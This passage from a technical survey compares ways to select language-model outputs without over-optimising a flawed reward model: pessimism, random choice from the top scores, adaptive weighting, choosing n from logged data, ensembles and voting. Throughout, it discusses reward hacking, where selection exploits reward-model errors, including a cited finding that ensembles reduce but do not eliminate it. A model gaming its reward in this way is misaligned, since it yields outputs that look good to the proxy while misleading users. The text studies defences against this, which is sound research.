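Across all tasks, base models and reward models, pessimism was more accurate in 28 of 44 comparisons and best-of-n in 15, with one tie. Many of these differences could be noise. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a value where best-of-n had often passed its peak. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring tuned best-of-n, because it was either more accurate or needed fewer samples.

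These experiments show that pessimism avoids the decline, but they give little reason to expect a higher peak. However, all the tasks use right-or-wrong scoring, and pessimism could in theory raise the peak more when rewards are finely graded.

### Choosing at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws $n$ responses, keeps the top $1/M$ by score, and returns one of those at random. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $M = 10$, it returns a random response from the top 100. If $n$ is no larger than $M$, only one response remains, so the rule is the same as best-of-n.

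The rule can also be derived from an objective that penalises a policy only where it makes a response more than $M$ times as likely as the base model does. The best policy under this objective samples from the top $1/M$ of the base model's responses. The rule relies on the ranking of responses and needs no acceptance step or separately estimated threshold.

Its regret in win rate is at most a constant times

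$$\mathcal{E}_M \;+\; M \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_M$ is again the loss from capping the comparison policy at $M$ times the base model's probabilities. In the best-of-n bound, the cost of ranking errors grows with $n$. Here it grows with $M$, so $n$ can be as large as the compute budget allows. Sriraman and Block also prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this rule by win rate, even with the best $\beta$.

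With reward model A and unlimited draws, choosing from the top seventh gives an average true reward of 0.87, higher than the best result from either best-of-n or pessimism. Choosing from the top hundredth gives zero, because that hundredth is exactly the worthless group.

Cautious selection lowers quality when the reward model's errors are harmless. With reward model B, which has independent normal noise, best-of-1,000 returns a response at the 97th percentile of quality on average. Choosing at random from B's top tenth reaches only about the 84th percentile, however many responses one draws. Even with a perfect reward model, a random response from the top tenth beats the base model in only 95% of comparisons.

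The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the rule on a language model. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when people don't need protection against the decline, because the rule performs similarly in those cases and still requires tuning $M$.

### Adapting the rule to each prompt

Since caution helps with some reward models and hurts with others, a rule could vary it from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the level of caution from the distribution of the highest scores. They sample one response from the pool, giving each a weight of

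$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{\hat r}{\tau}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

where scores lie between 0 and 1, $\tau$ sets the overall strength of selection, and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight becomes $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, which strongly favours high scores. At $\alpha = 2$ it is $1 + \hat r/\tau$, which favours them only mildly. With $\tau = 0.1$, a response that scores 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weights, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear ones.

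To choose $\alpha$, the method estimates how densely the scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. It takes the $K$ highest scores and computes

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $K$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. It then sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate over all prompts, so a typical prompt gets $\alpha = 1.5$.

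Hsu and colleagues call a large $\kappa$ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum of 1. This is different from the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With $\kappa = 4$, about 32% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with $\kappa = 0.25$ only one in a hundred million does. From an upper bound on regret, they argue for caution when many responses score near the maximum, because strong selection then adds little proxy reward and risks exploiting reward-model errors. If high scores are rare, strong selection is needed to find them.

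Tests of the adaptive rule used GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with up to 1,024 draws, three small base models and the same four reward models as Huang's group. Best-of-n and the exponential weights typically raised accuracy and then lowered it, while pessimism levelled off early. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, although another reward model scored the responses there in place of human judges.

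The early levelling-off may be partly due to the version of pessimism used in the comparison. Hsu and colleagues' formula weights each response in proportion to its score, without the threshold that Huang's group computes. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these weights cannot raise the average score above 0.67, while the thresholded rule can raise it as close to 1 as the user wants.

A more basic limitation is that the method uses only proxy scores. It therefore cannot distinguish between two reward models with identical score distributions, even if one gives its highest scores to the best responses and the other gives them to its worst errors. The estimate of $\kappa$ is also noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and the user still has to choose $\tau$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$.

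### Choosing n from data

Developers who have some measurements of true quality can keep ordinary best-of-n and use those measurements to choose a good n. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with only one measured response per prompt, for example from a log of user feedback.

Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by about $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. The method weights each logged response by this factor. A developer can estimate $u$ by sampling and scoring more responses to the same prompt, without measuring their true quality. Under best-of-8, a logged response at the 90th percentile counts 3.8 times as much as it would without selection, and one at the median counts 0.06 times as much. The weighted average of the logged rewards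 then estimates how well best-of-8 would do.

This estimate becomes noisy for large n. Under best-of-256, about 92% of the weight falls on the top 1% of responses, so a log of 1,000 prompts effectively contains about ten useful measurements. To reduce the noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts true reward. They average its predictions for the responses that best-of-n would select, then use the weighted log to correct its errors. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model predicts poorly, and a better model makes it more precise.

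In simulations with an inaccurate predictor, the predictor alone gave an estimate of best-of-256's value that was off by 0.37. The corrected estimate was off by 0.003 on average, but its 95% confidence interval was 0.46 wide, compared with 0.05 for best-of-8.

Choosing the n with the highest estimated improvement can mean choosing one whose estimate is too high by chance. A more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence limit on each n's improvement over a single response, adjusted for comparing several values of n. It picks the n with the highest limit, or returns a single unselected response if no limit is above zero. With enough data, the chance of choosing an n that makes the output worse stays below a level the user sets.

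On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues scored responses from three small language models with a version of OASST. As the number of draws n increased, the average proxy score of the selected response rose for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 draws or relying on the predictor alone often gave lower accuracy than no selection. The corrected estimates worked much better, and the cautious rule led to the fewest harmful choices.

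This method can find the n at which best-of-n output quality peaks, but it can't raise that peak. It also chooses one n for all prompts, although the best n may vary a lot between them.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so unlike a new selection rule, it can add information. Averaging the scores reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose five reward models each have as much noise as B. If their errors are independent, averaging cuts the noise variance to a fifth, which raises the real part of any gain in proxy reward from 50% to 83% and pairwise accuracy from 75% to 87%. But if half of each model's noise variance is common to all of them, the real part rises only to 63%, and adding more models could not raise it above 67%.

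Taking the lowest score guards against rare, severe errors. If each of five members independently gives a worthless response a top score 1% of the time, all five do so only once in ten billion cases. But a single member can eliminate a good response by underrating it. And if all five learned the same flaw from the same comparisons, the lowest score is as wrong as the others.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in 2023 with the five proxies described earlier, which differed only in their random seed. They tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. The last two rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

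Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when the members had been pretrained from different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning differed. But even separately pretrained members learn from the same annotators. If those annotators overrate long answers, the members will tend to overrate them too, and neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement will help.

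### Voting among the samples

When responses end in a short answer such as a number, a system can use majority voting, which returns the most common answer instead of the highest-scoring response and needs no reward model. Majority voting takes into account how often the base model gives each answer, which best-of-n ignores and the scores may not reflect.

Voting beats a weak verifier when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With enough draws, voting is right almost every time. If the verifier's ROC curve has a slope of 5 at the origin, the formula for the false-positive limit gives best-of-n a maximum accuracy of 88%. If the base model is right only 40% of the time, voting is almost always wrong, but best-of-n with the same verifier can still reach 77%.

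As the number of draws grows, accuracy under voting approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and they report that the vote settles within a few dozen draws.

Voting can therefore produce a peak without any reward model. Suppose the base model solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a given problem when it fails.

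| Draws | Easier half | Harder half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 63% |
| 9 | 98% | 38% | 68% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Voting improves quickly on the easier problems and then slowly fails on the harder ones.

Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of all the responses that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. With many draws, an answer's total is proportional to its frequency times its average score. A correct answer that appears 40% of the time can beat a wrong one that appears 60% of the time if its average score is more than 1.5 times as high. When the reward model is informative enough, weighted voting therefore isn't limited to the most common answer, as majority voting is.

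Weighted voting also tolerates rare scoring errors that would make best-of-n fail. Suppose a reward model gives 99% of wrong answers an average score of 0.3 and the other 1% the maximum score of 1. The high scores raise the average for wrong answers only to 0.307, which hardly affects the vote. But if no correct answer scores as high, best-of-n with enough draws will nearly always return one of the wrong answers that scored 1. If the reward model is instead reliable only at the very top of its range, best-of-n can find a rare correct answer that a weighted vote would miss.

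Combining scores with votes can also save compute. A discriminative verifier outputs only a score, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning first, which takes much more compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that discriminative verifiers could do worse on their own, but when combined with voting they were more accurate than generative verification at the same compute budget, because they left more compute for generating answers. These methods need answers that can be matched, so they don't carry over directly to open-ended writing, where almost every response is different.
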